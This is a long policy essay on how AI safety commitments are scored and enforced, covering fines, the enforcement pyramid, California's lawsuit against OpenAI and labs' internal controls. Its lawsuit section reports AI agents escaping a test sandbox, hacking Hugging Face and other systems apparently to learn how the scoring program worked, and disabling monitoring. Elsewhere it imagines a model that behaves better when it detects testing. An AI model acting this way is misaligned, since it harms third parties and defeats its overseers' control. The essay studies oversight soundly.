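Published tests may also have little influence on a company's decision. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.7 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the evidence, Anthropic based that conclusion on the trend in its models' general capabilities and on the judgement of the official responsible for the framework, who talked to staff and observed how research was going. Anthropic ran task-based tests of the same ability but did not use them for the decision.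 The official's judgement may well have been better than the tests, but a reader who evaluated the tests would be evaluating evidence that Anthropic did not use. An assessor should ask the official what would have changed his mind.

Developers' reports have improved in at least one respect. When Bowen and colleagues reviewed models from 2024 and early 2025, OpenAI's o1 was the only one whose developer had reported tests both before and after safeguards were added. Anthropic had published only tests from before safeguards for Claude 3.5, Google had published only tests from after safeguards for Gemini 1.5, and Meta had offered one vague sentence on weapons risks for Llama 3.1. By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were all reporting tests on versions of their models that refuse few or no requests. But the index found no published evaluation of biological or cyber risks for DeepSeek's V4.

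### What the scorecards measure

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on evidence they had published themselves by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

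These scores measure disclosure. A company received a zero if it had done nothing, if it had done the work but not published it, or if it had published it somewhere the researchers didn't find. Scores for protecting model weights were among the lowest, with most companies receiving zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that firms may have good security reasons for not publishing this information. They also point out that at least one company met each indicator for weight security, so most of the others could probably publish more.

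A high score can be just as misleading. Companies averaged 92% on the commitment to label AI-generated audio and images, partly because those that made no such products passed automatically. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms keeps some abuse from being detected.

The percentages also depend more on judgement than they appear to. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 75.6% of them, then settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors. A single company's score can also shift an average noticeably. The paper gives the mean for weight security as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, which is exactly the difference between scoring Palantir at zero, as the text does, and at 100%, as the table does.

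Some companies had published accounts of how they kept the commitments, but the researchers didn't always accept them. Meta counted its public releases about its models as information sharing, but the researchers required sharing beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited its scheme for rewarding people who report security flaws, but didn't specify that it covered the company's AI systems.

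The Future of Life Institute's index relies more on expert judgement. For the July 2026 edition, staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to June 3, and seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is 4). OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

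The reviewers complained that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its evaluations, and that some pay their outside testers. In the survey, Google DeepMind said that it pays testers for their time and never makes payment depend on their conclusions. OpenAI said that it gives testers credits to use its models, mainly for the evaluations, and doesn't consider the credits a financial incentive.

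The index's compilers acknowledge that they can't verify what companies tell them and have to assume that official reports are truthful. They also say they can't assess spending on weight security, which companies rarely disclose, and may undervalue safety culture because it is hard to document. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, including one for whether the company answered the survey. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs.

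When a company has published nothing about a safety practice, a survey can sometimes show whether it did the work. Z.ai answered that it had commissioned no independent testing of its model for dangerous capabilities before release. That is a failure to do the work, and the company deserves some credit for admitting it. If a company doesn't reply, readers can't tell from the missing information whether it did the testing. An assessor with access to the company should therefore use a low public score to decide what to ask about, and give full marks for work that the company did well but kept confidential.

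### Scoring two developers

Suppose two AI developers, Alder and Birch, have both learned what assessors look for and submit identical checklists. Each reports that 10% of its technical staff work on safety, that outside testers had 20 business days, that each test attempt had a budget of 50 million tokens, that it tested its model before and after adding safeguards, and that it delayed one release because of a test. An assessor opens the files and scores each item 0, 1 or 2.

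| Indicator | Evidence at Alder | Alder | Evidence at Birch | Birch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Half the team adjusts the chatbot's tone | 1 | Most of the team studies dangerous capabilities | 2 |
| Testers' time | Testers had an early version that refused half their questions | 0 | Testers had the right version, but a week late | 1 |
| Elicitation | One scaffold, never adjusted | 0 | Four scaffolds, with notes on why three failed | 2 |
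| Safeguards | Proper test before; afterwards, 20 attacks copied from the internet | 1 | Hired specialists attacked for three weeks, and one got through | 2 |
| Changed decision | Minutes blame the delay on a shortage of servers | 0 | Delay began two days after the test, and engineers fixed the flaw | 2 |
| **Total** | | **2** | | **9** |

Elicitation and the changed decision together account for four of the seven points separating the companies. In both cases, the useful evidence was something staff wrote at the time for their own purposes, such as notes on a failed scaffold or the minutes of a meeting. The companies differed by only one point on headcount, and a more generous assessor might have scored them equally. A few such disagreements wouldn't erase a seven-point gap, but a gap of one or two points would mean very little.

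### When the score carries a reward

Now suppose the regulator announces that any developer with at least 7 points will be exempt from inspection for a year. Alder transfers the people who adjust the chatbot's tone to another department and, on paper, replaces them with security engineers it already employed (one point). It gives outside testers the right version on time (two points). It writes a script that generates dozens of slightly different scaffolds and a note on how each one failed (two points). Finally, it announces a March 1 date for a release it had always planned for March 15, then attributes the "delay" to a minor finding (two points). Alder's score rises from 2 to 9, but only giving the testers the right version made anyone safer.

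Birch tests its new model honestly this year. The model is poor at hacking, and its success rate stops rising at 5 million tokens, so the testers sensibly stop there. The assessor is used to budgets of 50 million tokens and takes off a point, then takes off two more because the tests find nothing that calls for a delay. Birch's score falls to 6, so the regulator inspects Birch and leaves Alder alone.

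Suppose that in a typical year, tests change a release decision at 80% of earnest developers and 20% of those going through the motions. An assessor who thinks a company is equally likely to be either kind, and then sees such a change, should be 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2), or 80%, confident that the company is earnest. If the reward leads 75% of the developers going through the motions to stage a changed decision, her confidence should be only 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.75), or about 52%. That is barely above the 50% she started with, so the indicator has become almost worthless, even though earnest developers behave as before.

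Keeping the indicators secret would slow this down, but companies can fairly expect to know how the regulator will judge them. A better compromise is to publish the indicators without revealing in advance which evidence the assessor will examine. Alder would know that the assessor cares about changed decisions, but not which meeting's minutes she will request or which tester she will interview. A company that scores 9 should still be subject to random inspections.

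## Penalising a company that breaks the rules

Suppose the regulator asks Alder for the logs of a required test and discovers that Alder never ran it. The regulator can now prove a gross violation and must decide how to respond. Its decision will affect how carefully Alder tests its next model and whether Alder or Birch will volunteer bad news.

### The enforcer's choices

The table lists the main options. An enforcer can usually combine several of them, though some need a court's approval.

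| Measure | What it means for Alder | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The regulator tells Alder that it broke the rule | Costs Alder nothing |
| Corrective order | Alder must run the test and prove that it did | Alder pays only what it should have spent already |
| Fine | Alder pays a sum up to a legal maximum | The maximum may be less than Alder saved |
| Lawsuit | A judge decides whether Alder broke the law, and can order changes | Slow, and the evidence has to convince the judge |
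| Surrender of profits | Alder gives up what it gained from the breach | Alder is no worse off than if it had complied |
| Restriction or removal from the market | Alder can't sell the model, or can sell it only to some customers | Hurts the customers too |

Even a warning can be useful, because a company that has received one can't later claim it was unaware of the problem, which makes a heavier penalty easier to justify. For example, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that it had joined a coalition of 15 states demanding answers from OpenAI after the company's agents hacked Hugging Face.

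Making a company surrender the profits from a violation is a weak deterrent by itself. In the earlier example, skipping a test saved the company $50 million, and the regulator could prove the omission half the time. If the regulator only takes back the $50 million, the company still keeps $25 million on average. The regulator has to add a fine of more than $50 million to make skipping the test unprofitable. A corrective order has the same weakness, because a company that waits for the order pays for the test only if it gets caught. But the order does get the model tested, which a fine alone does not.

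### The enforcement pyramid

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, proposes an order in which to use such measures. They draw it as a pyramid. Most cases stay at the base, where the regulator explains the rule and asks the company to put things right. If the company doesn't, the regulator sends a warning letter, then seeks a civil penalty, then a criminal one. At the top, it suspends or revokes the company's licence. The regulator moves back down once the company cooperates.

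Persuasion takes few resources, and it doesn't antagonise a company that broke a rule by mistake and would willingly fix the problem. The company's response also helps the regulator tell honest mistakes from calculated violations. But persuasion works on calculating companies only if they expect heavier penalties for not complying.

Ayres and Braithwaite build on a game in which a company and a regulator meet repeatedly. Suppose a good relationship with the regulator is worth $30 million a year to Alder, because it brings faster reviews and fewer inspections. The regulator withdraws these benefits for three years from any company it catches cheating, so Alder would risk $90 million to save $40 million on a shallow test. Cheating would lose Alder money on average if the regulator caught it more than about 44% of the time. If the regulator catches it only 2% of the time, the expected loss is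 $1.8 million, so cheating pays. Alder can also answer every letter politely and stay at the base of the pyramid for years.

The EU's AI Act has most of the pyramid's levels. The European Commission can start with a structured dialogue and make any safety commitments the developer offers there legally binding. It can also request corrective measures, fine a developer that ignores them and, at the top of the pyramid, have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. California's SB 53 provides for little beyond fines. The state cannot revoke a developer's licence, because developers do not need one to train or release a model.

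Under the pyramid, penalties depend mainly on how a company responds, but they should also rise with the seriousness of the breach. The economist George Stigler explained why in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970). If a thief faces the same punishment for taking $5 as for taking $5,000, he may as well take $5,000.

Suppose Alder misses the deadline for reporting an incident. If it admits the delay, it will be fined $1 million. If it instead falsifies the date on which it discovered the incident, there is a one in five chance that the regulator will find out. If the false date adds only another $1 million to the fine, lying costs Alder $400,000 on average, which is less than the fine for admitting the delay. Honesty is cheaper only if the combined penalty for the delay and the false date exceeds $5 million.

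The regulator should also consider how serious the breach is when deciding where on the pyramid to start. A friendly letter is a sensible response to a missing page in a safety framework, but it would be reckless if Alder were about to release a model that could help people build biological weapons, because the regulator might not get a second chance to prevent the harm.

### The maximum fines

Article 101 of the AI Act caps fines for developers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that this applies to any company offering such a model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, so it can't fine every offender the maximum.

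SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that these penalties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, and that private citizens can't sue over violations. New York's RAISE Act will allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The legislature first passed maximums of $10 million and $30 million, but negotiations with the governor lowered them.

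The next table applies these maximums to a company with a turnover of $20 billion, using the earlier probabilities of proof (50% for a skipped test and 2% for a shallow one). For simplicity, each skipped or shallow test counts as one violation.

| Law | Maximum fine | Expected fine, skipped test | Expected fine, shallow test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | $600 million | $300 million | $12 million |
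| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | $1.5 million | $60,000 |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | $500,000 | $20,000 |
| SB 53 | $1 million | $500,000 | $20,000 |
| *What the company saves* | | *$50 million* | *$40 million* |

The EU's maximum fine is easily enough to deter this company from skipping the test, but not from running a shallow one. Even then, the company will only be deterred from skipping the test if the Commission is willing to impose a large fine. If the Commission fined a first offender a tenth of the maximum, or $60 million, the expected fine would fall to $30 million and skipping the test would be profitable.

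The American maximums deter neither violation in this example. California would have to count 100 separate violations to match the $50 million saved by skipping a test. Proving breaches more often wouldn't help either, because even a guaranteed fine of $1 million is far less than the $40 million saved by shallow testing. In the EU, better monitoring could deter shallow testing, because a $600 million fine would make it unprofitable if the Commission proved it only about 7% of the time.

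Restricting sales could cost the company more than any fine. If a quarter of its turnover comes from the EU, a three-month ban would cost it $1.25 billion in revenue, more than twice the maximum fine. But if the Commission can prove only 2% of cases of shallow testing, the expected cost of a ban is just $25 million, and shallow testing is still more profitable for the company.

SB 53's fines still have some use. A company may lose customers, staff or investors if it is publicly found to have broken a safety law. The law also deters violations that save a company very little, such as failing to publish a document it has already written.

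### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

From July 11 to 13, 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face after escaping a testing environment that was supposed to be isolated. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI said the agents got in using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. METR, the independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

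California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September. His office then served OpenAI with a subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving its models. On November 16, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

#### What the state alleges

In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office mainly alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, which made the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state says OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control. It also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's systems.

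The state also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, and that its agents attacked or gained access to other targets, including code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases with sensitive health information. A swarm of agents allegedly obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". That figure comes from OpenAI, which the state says admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) rightly cautions that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, since a loss of control might include an agent ignoring an instruction without doing any damage.

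The state also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation. It says the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If that is accurate, OpenAI's answers resemble minimum compliance, since it replied but told the state little. A court would have to decide whether OpenAI withheld anything the subpoenas required.

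Testers often have to omit or remove a model's safeguards, as Birch does, to find out what it can do. A penalty that led companies to test only models with their safeguards on would make testing worse. In its complaint, the state objects that OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes" safeguards from its models during experiments and training, but any fault is more likely to lie in how OpenAI contained and monitored those models. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports METR's testimony to Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on prompts to restrain them.

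#### The legal theories

One of the state's two claims is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state argues that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.

The other claim is that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. The state doesn't have to show that OpenAI broke a promise, so this claim could also work against a developer that promises nothing.

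Courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends beyond its traditional subjects, such as pollution and blocked roads. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld a nuisance finding against companies that promoted lead paint for use inside homes. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly because it didn't want nuisance law to govern the sale of lawful products. OpenAI could argue that judges shouldn't use such a broad doctrine to write safety rules for AI. California could reply that the Hugging Face attack did not result from selling a product, since it occurred during OpenAI's own experiments.

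#### Why not SB 53

California's AI safety law, SB 53, was in force when the attack happened, but the complaint's title page cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the attack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face attack apparently caused neither. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law limits that term to risks that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

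The definition also includes a model that deceives its developer to subvert safety controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. According to the Associated Press, Bonta noted that OpenAI had reported in October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That seems closer to the definition than the attack, though the state would still have to prove the greater risk.

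The alleged breaches of internal policies would violate SB 53 only if those policies were part of OpenAI's published safety framework. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed how hard a framework's wording can be to apply. Even with a clear win, the state could have collected at most $1 million per violation.

OpenAI said in August that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*), although it had previously opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A company may change its mind after a serious incident, and it might also find a new statutory duty easier to predict than a nuisance suit.

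#### What the state wants

The state wants injunctions, civil penalties, surrender of profits, and the return of money or property that OpenAI acquired through unfair competition. The injunctions could matter most. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that they would force OpenAI to introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, says the state also wants monetary damages, but the title of the complaint mentions only penalties and equitable remedies such as injunctions.

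The civil penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both named defendants, the total would be only $400,000. If it instead found that a million customers had each received a misleading statement, and counted each statement as a violation, the maximum would be $5 billion. In a case about the marketing of pelvic mesh implants, a California judge counted some 275,000 violations by Johnson & Johnson and imposed $1,250 for each, for a total of $344 million, which an appeals court reduced to $302 million. A small penalty per violation can therefore add up to more than SB 53's $1 million, though neither side can know the total in advance.

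With an injunction, the state would again have to verify the company's effort. A judge could order OpenAI to monitor its test environments around the clock, and OpenAI could comply by having one tired employee watch a screen. It would be more useful to order regular tests in which outside attackers try to break out of the environment, because the court could check whether they succeeded.

#### OpenAI's reply

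OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. He also said it had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to do so.

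Other laboratories have had similar failures, including the break-ins by Claude models that Anthropic disclosed. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta said in September his office was also examining Anthropic, so OpenAI may simply be the first company he sued. The complaint of unfairness would be stronger if California took no action over comparable failures at other companies. But even if the problem is common, that doesn't show that OpenAI took reasonable precautions against it.

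Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reports that Bonta defended the case in his weekly newsletter six days after the suit was filed, but mentions no ruling on the allegations or further filing.

Hugging Face discovered the attack and OpenAI supplied the number of incidents, so the case doesn't show that California can detect poor safety work. The state has yet to prove that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate, but a break-in at another company gives it far stronger evidence than a shallow test that harmed nobody would.

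#### The federal inquiry

An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters on September 30, 2026 that the agency was also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice unless the company has broken a specific rule. It normally obtains an order first, then seeks penalties if the company violates it. Its powers therefore increase in steps, as in the pyramid, but a developer that deceives the public once may escape a fine.

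### When a fine becomes a price

A fine can weaken people's existing reasons for following a rule. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes arrived late to collect their children. After four weeks of observation at all ten, six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $3, for parents more than ten minutes late, while the other four made no change.

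Late arrivals at the six centres rose over the next few weeks and settled at almost twice their original level. The centres abolished the fine after 12 weeks, but parents kept arriving late just as often. Lateness at the other four centres didn't change noticeably.

The parents may have felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, until the fine made lateness seem like a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that parents hadn't known how the centre would react if they were often late, and may have learned from the fine that the worst that would happen was paying 10 shekels.

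The fine was small compared with the roughly 1,400 shekels a month that parents paid for day care. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is much smaller relative to a large developer's finances. A company with an annual turnover of $20 billion takes in that much about every 26 minutes. Its leaders might have hesitated to break a safety law if they didn't know the penalty, but they could treat a known fine as a modest cost of releasing a model early.

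The comparison has limits. Parents dealt with teachers they knew, while a company's board may never have felt guilty about its regulator. The experiment also tested only a small fine, and a large one might well have made the parents arrive on time. The greater danger may be that a fine changes how people inside the company talk about safety. A tester who used to argue that a shallow test was wrong may find her colleagues now discussing whether it is worth the fine.

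A regulator can make it harder for a company to treat a fine as a price by also ordering it to fix the problem and by raising the fine sharply for each repeat breach. Alder might pay $1 million to skip a test once, but it couldn't keep paying to skip tests if the second breach cost $50 million and the third led to a ban on sales.

### When penalties discourage disclosure

Much of the evidence that California uses against OpenAI came from OpenAI itself. Bonta cited the count of more than 80 incidents, the company's report on agents that could disable monitoring, and a later research report finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A lawyer at another developer could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to count incidents or publish such research.

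Suppose Alder discovers that its agents have broken into another company's server, which carries a $10 million fine. If Alder conceals the incident, the regulator has a 10% chance of finding out. Reporting it would cost Alder $10 million, while concealing it would cost $1 million on average. For concealment to cost more than reporting, the fine for a concealed incident would have to exceed $100 million.

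It could also charge less for incidents that companies report, as the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell proposed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). If the fine for a reported incident is slightly under $1 million, Alder expects to pay less by reporting it than by hiding it. The rule deters break-ins almost as well as before, because the expected fine is still about $1 million. But the regulator learns about the incident every time, instead of one time in ten, and can warn the victim.

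A discount for reporting incidents doesn't help with those Alder never notices. If Alder expects a fine for each incident it discovers, even a reduced one, it has a reason to monitor its agents less. The regulator therefore has to penalise poor monitoring separately, and shouldn't reduce that penalty just because Alder reported the few incidents it noticed.

California also has good reason to punish companies for withholding information. If the state's account of the subpoenas is right, and a settlement treated OpenAI's published reports as sufficient, other companies would learn that they can publish what they like and withhold the rest. A court could reduce this risk by giving the company credit for information it volunteered and imposing a separate penalty for anything it unlawfully withheld.

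### Sanctions too heavy to use

A regulator may be unwilling to use its most powerful sanction. Removing a leading model from the market would disrupt hospitals, banks and software companies that rely on it, and many of them would blame the regulator. The developer might also create political opposition to the ban, for example by threatening to move jobs elsewhere.

California could lose a lot of money if it penalised AI companies harshly. The Los Angeles Times, in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, cites a report that the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to budget projections, this money is helping to turn the state's deficit into a surplus. Bonta still sued OpenAI, but he asked the court to make it test more safely, which is much less drastic than trying to shut it down.

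Ayres and Braithwaite warn that a regulator whose only sanction is drastic may find it politically impossible to use that sanction except in extreme cases, and that companies will realise this. Suppose a ban would cost Alder $1.25 billion, but the regulator would impose it after only one in a hundred proven breaches. A proven breach would then cost Alder $12.5 million on average. If the regulator instead imposed a $100 million fine after half of all proven breaches, the average cost would be $50 million, so the smaller sanction would deter Alder more.

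The regulator can make the top of the pyramid more credible by adding steps just below it. It could stop Alder from signing up new customers while existing ones kept their access. It could restrict a model's advanced hacking abilities to a few vetted security firms and leave the ordinary version on sale. Or it could fine Alder daily until it completed the missing test. These measures pressure Alder while harming customers less, so the regulator is more likely to use them.

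It could also publish in advance which breaches will trigger which measures. This would make it harder to back down under pressure, though Alder could then work out how far it can go before triggering a measure. An emergency power to stop a release at once should remain outside the published schedule, because a company's first serious breach might be its most dangerous.

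## Enforcing safety rules among a laboratory's own staff

Suppose Alder's chief executive wants the kind of test Birch runs. She has more power over her staff than any regulator has over her, and in California she can usually dismiss them without proving anything to a court. But most of her controls guard against plain breaches, and few make anyone search harder.

### What a leader can control

Many personnel controls protect the model's weights and other secrets. The first is vetting, in which the company checks a candidate's history and perhaps any ties to foreign governments. Vetting may keep out a spy, but a clean record doesn't show that someone will test a model carefully.

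After hiring staff, a laboratory can limit their access. Anthropic's public history of its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026) describes the limits it was planning in October 2024. Each role would have only the permissions it needed, and nobody would have standing access to the model weights. To get temporary access, an employee would have to give a reason, confirm the request with a hardware device and get a colleague's approval. Anthropic also planned to put fake weights on its systems and watch for anyone who opened them. Two-person approval helps even when the second person is inattentive, because a thief still has to recruit or deceive them.

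In May 2025, Anthropic amended the security standard behind these plans to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the threats it covers. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) recommends much more for the industry as a whole. Once AI can do most of the work of top research teams, a developer should be able to argue that even malicious insiders with full access couldn't cause a catastrophe. That would probably require controls on everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic doesn't promise to meet this standard alone, but it plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for problems, including worrying behaviour by employees.

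Release sign-off requires a named person to approve a model before the company releases it. This gives the company someone to hold responsible, but that person normally sees the test report and not the runs behind it. A signer who asks to see the failed runs will learn more than one who reads only the summary.

Leaders also depend on staff to report breaches, but the number of reports is hard to interpret. In the 1990s Amy Edmondson, a researcher on organisations, studied nursing teams in two hospitals and found that better-led teams recorded more medication errors, apparently because their nurses were more willing to admit them. If a laboratory has no internal reports, its staff may be afraid to make them.

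Discipline and dismissal are easiest to use against clear breaches, but they can also frighten people who raise concerns. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He said that the document in question was harmless and that his memo to the board about poor security had also counted against him. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal. Whichever account is right, other employees would have had reason to hesitate before raising similar concerns.

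### Who holds the powers

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as it stood in mid-2026, internal experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and a designated employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. After deciding, they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. The board and the trust must approve a report only when Anthropic's case for proceeding depends heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose.

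The Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy, makes sure safety work has enough resources and receives reports of breaches. He could therefore be judging a complaint about his own decision. Anthropic deals with this by letting staff take complaints to more than one person, including an executive who doesn't work under the officer. If the complaint is about the officer himself, one recipient must be a board member.

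Staff may report anonymously. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms, record its findings and protect whoever made the report. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, confirmed or not, and is told promptly about any confirmed breach with a material safety risk. Anthropic can then choose whether to tell the public. In early 2026 it added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation, which should help those who aren't sure enough to accuse anyone.

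About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. The review focuses on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could confirm that the experts wrote a report and the officials approved it without finding out whether anyone had looked hard for danger.

In October 2024, Anthropic published a review of its first policy. It admitted that one round of evaluations had been three days late and that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The delay was easy to detect, and Anthropic said the extra days had improved the testing. The gaps in elicitation were harder to detect and much closer to the purpose of the tests, though Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated the models. It responded by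 extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six, so that staff wouldn't rush them, and by tracking gaps in elicitation.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can accept or reject the advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI (2025) says the committee has authority to delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved, but Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, writes that the committee "supposedly" has this power. Employees can report breaches through OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy.

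These arrangements may change. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document explaining how it meets new legal requirements, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). By August, after the Hugging Face attack, the company had decided to rewrite the framework, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

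Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework spreads the responsibility over several committees. Under the February 2025 version, when a model approached a dangerous capability, bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council or its Responsibility and Safety Council would review and approve the response. That version had no procedure comparable to Anthropic's for handling reported breaches. An employee who thought a response inadequate would also have found it harder to tell whose decision to challenge, since several bodies could have made it.

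### Did OpenAI dissolve its Preparedness team?

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied disbanding it. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports both accounts and says the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. OpenAI gave the same denial to ETV Bharat, which published it in *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026).

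Both sides agree that senior staff in separate teams now lead the work on biological risk and on cybersecurity, and that Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February, moved to studying AI that improves itself. OpenAI says that the senior staff all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The two sides disagree about whether the people who remain still make up a team. An outsider can't settle that, and whether they are called a team matters less than whether anyone still compares the risks across subjects and can take an unwelcome conclusion to OpenAI's leadership.

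Either structure is defensible. Specialists who sit with the engineers see problems earlier, and warnings sent to a central team can pile up unread. But specialists who sit with the engineers may come to share their deadlines. TNW points out that under the old arrangement, regulators and staff could afterwards point to a named team that had made the assessment.

Even at full strength, the team could not have stopped a release by itself, because leadership could reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice. A reorganisation would mainly affect the quality of the evidence decision-makers receive.

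The report was easy to believe because OpenAI had closed similar teams before. In May 2024 it disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than humans, and later that year it disbanded its AGI Readiness team. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes another closure in early 2026, when seven employees moved to other teams.

### What the controls miss

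Suppose an engineer at Alder notices that the model behaves better when it seems to detect that it is being tested. Looking into this would take two months and annoy the colleagues waiting to release the model, so she doesn't mention it. Nobody can discipline her for staying silent, because nobody else knows what she noticed.

Her colleague picks the exercises for the hacking test. He has seen the model struggle with one type of network, so he picks many exercises that use it. Each exercise is reasonable, and he may not admit to himself why he chose them. The rest of the team never asks whether the model could help someone attack water systems, because no rule mentions them.

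Alder's chief executive could expose the badly chosen exercises as a regulator might, by having other people repeat a sample of the tests with their own exercises. But that would recover the engineer's idea only by luck. Demanding more detailed records might make things worse if keeping them takes time away from the search, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

### Why dismissal is a weak threat

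The threat of dismissal deters people only if they have something to lose. The economists Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz used this point in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (1984) to explain why employers pay more than they need to fill a job. A worker who could immediately get an identical job would lose nothing by being fired for slacking, so an employer that can't watch him all day pays extra to make the job worth keeping. If every employer does this, the higher wages leave some people out of work, and the risk of unemployment keeps those with jobs working hard.

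In their model, a worker does the job properly only if

w ≥ w₀ + e + (e/q)(a + b + r)

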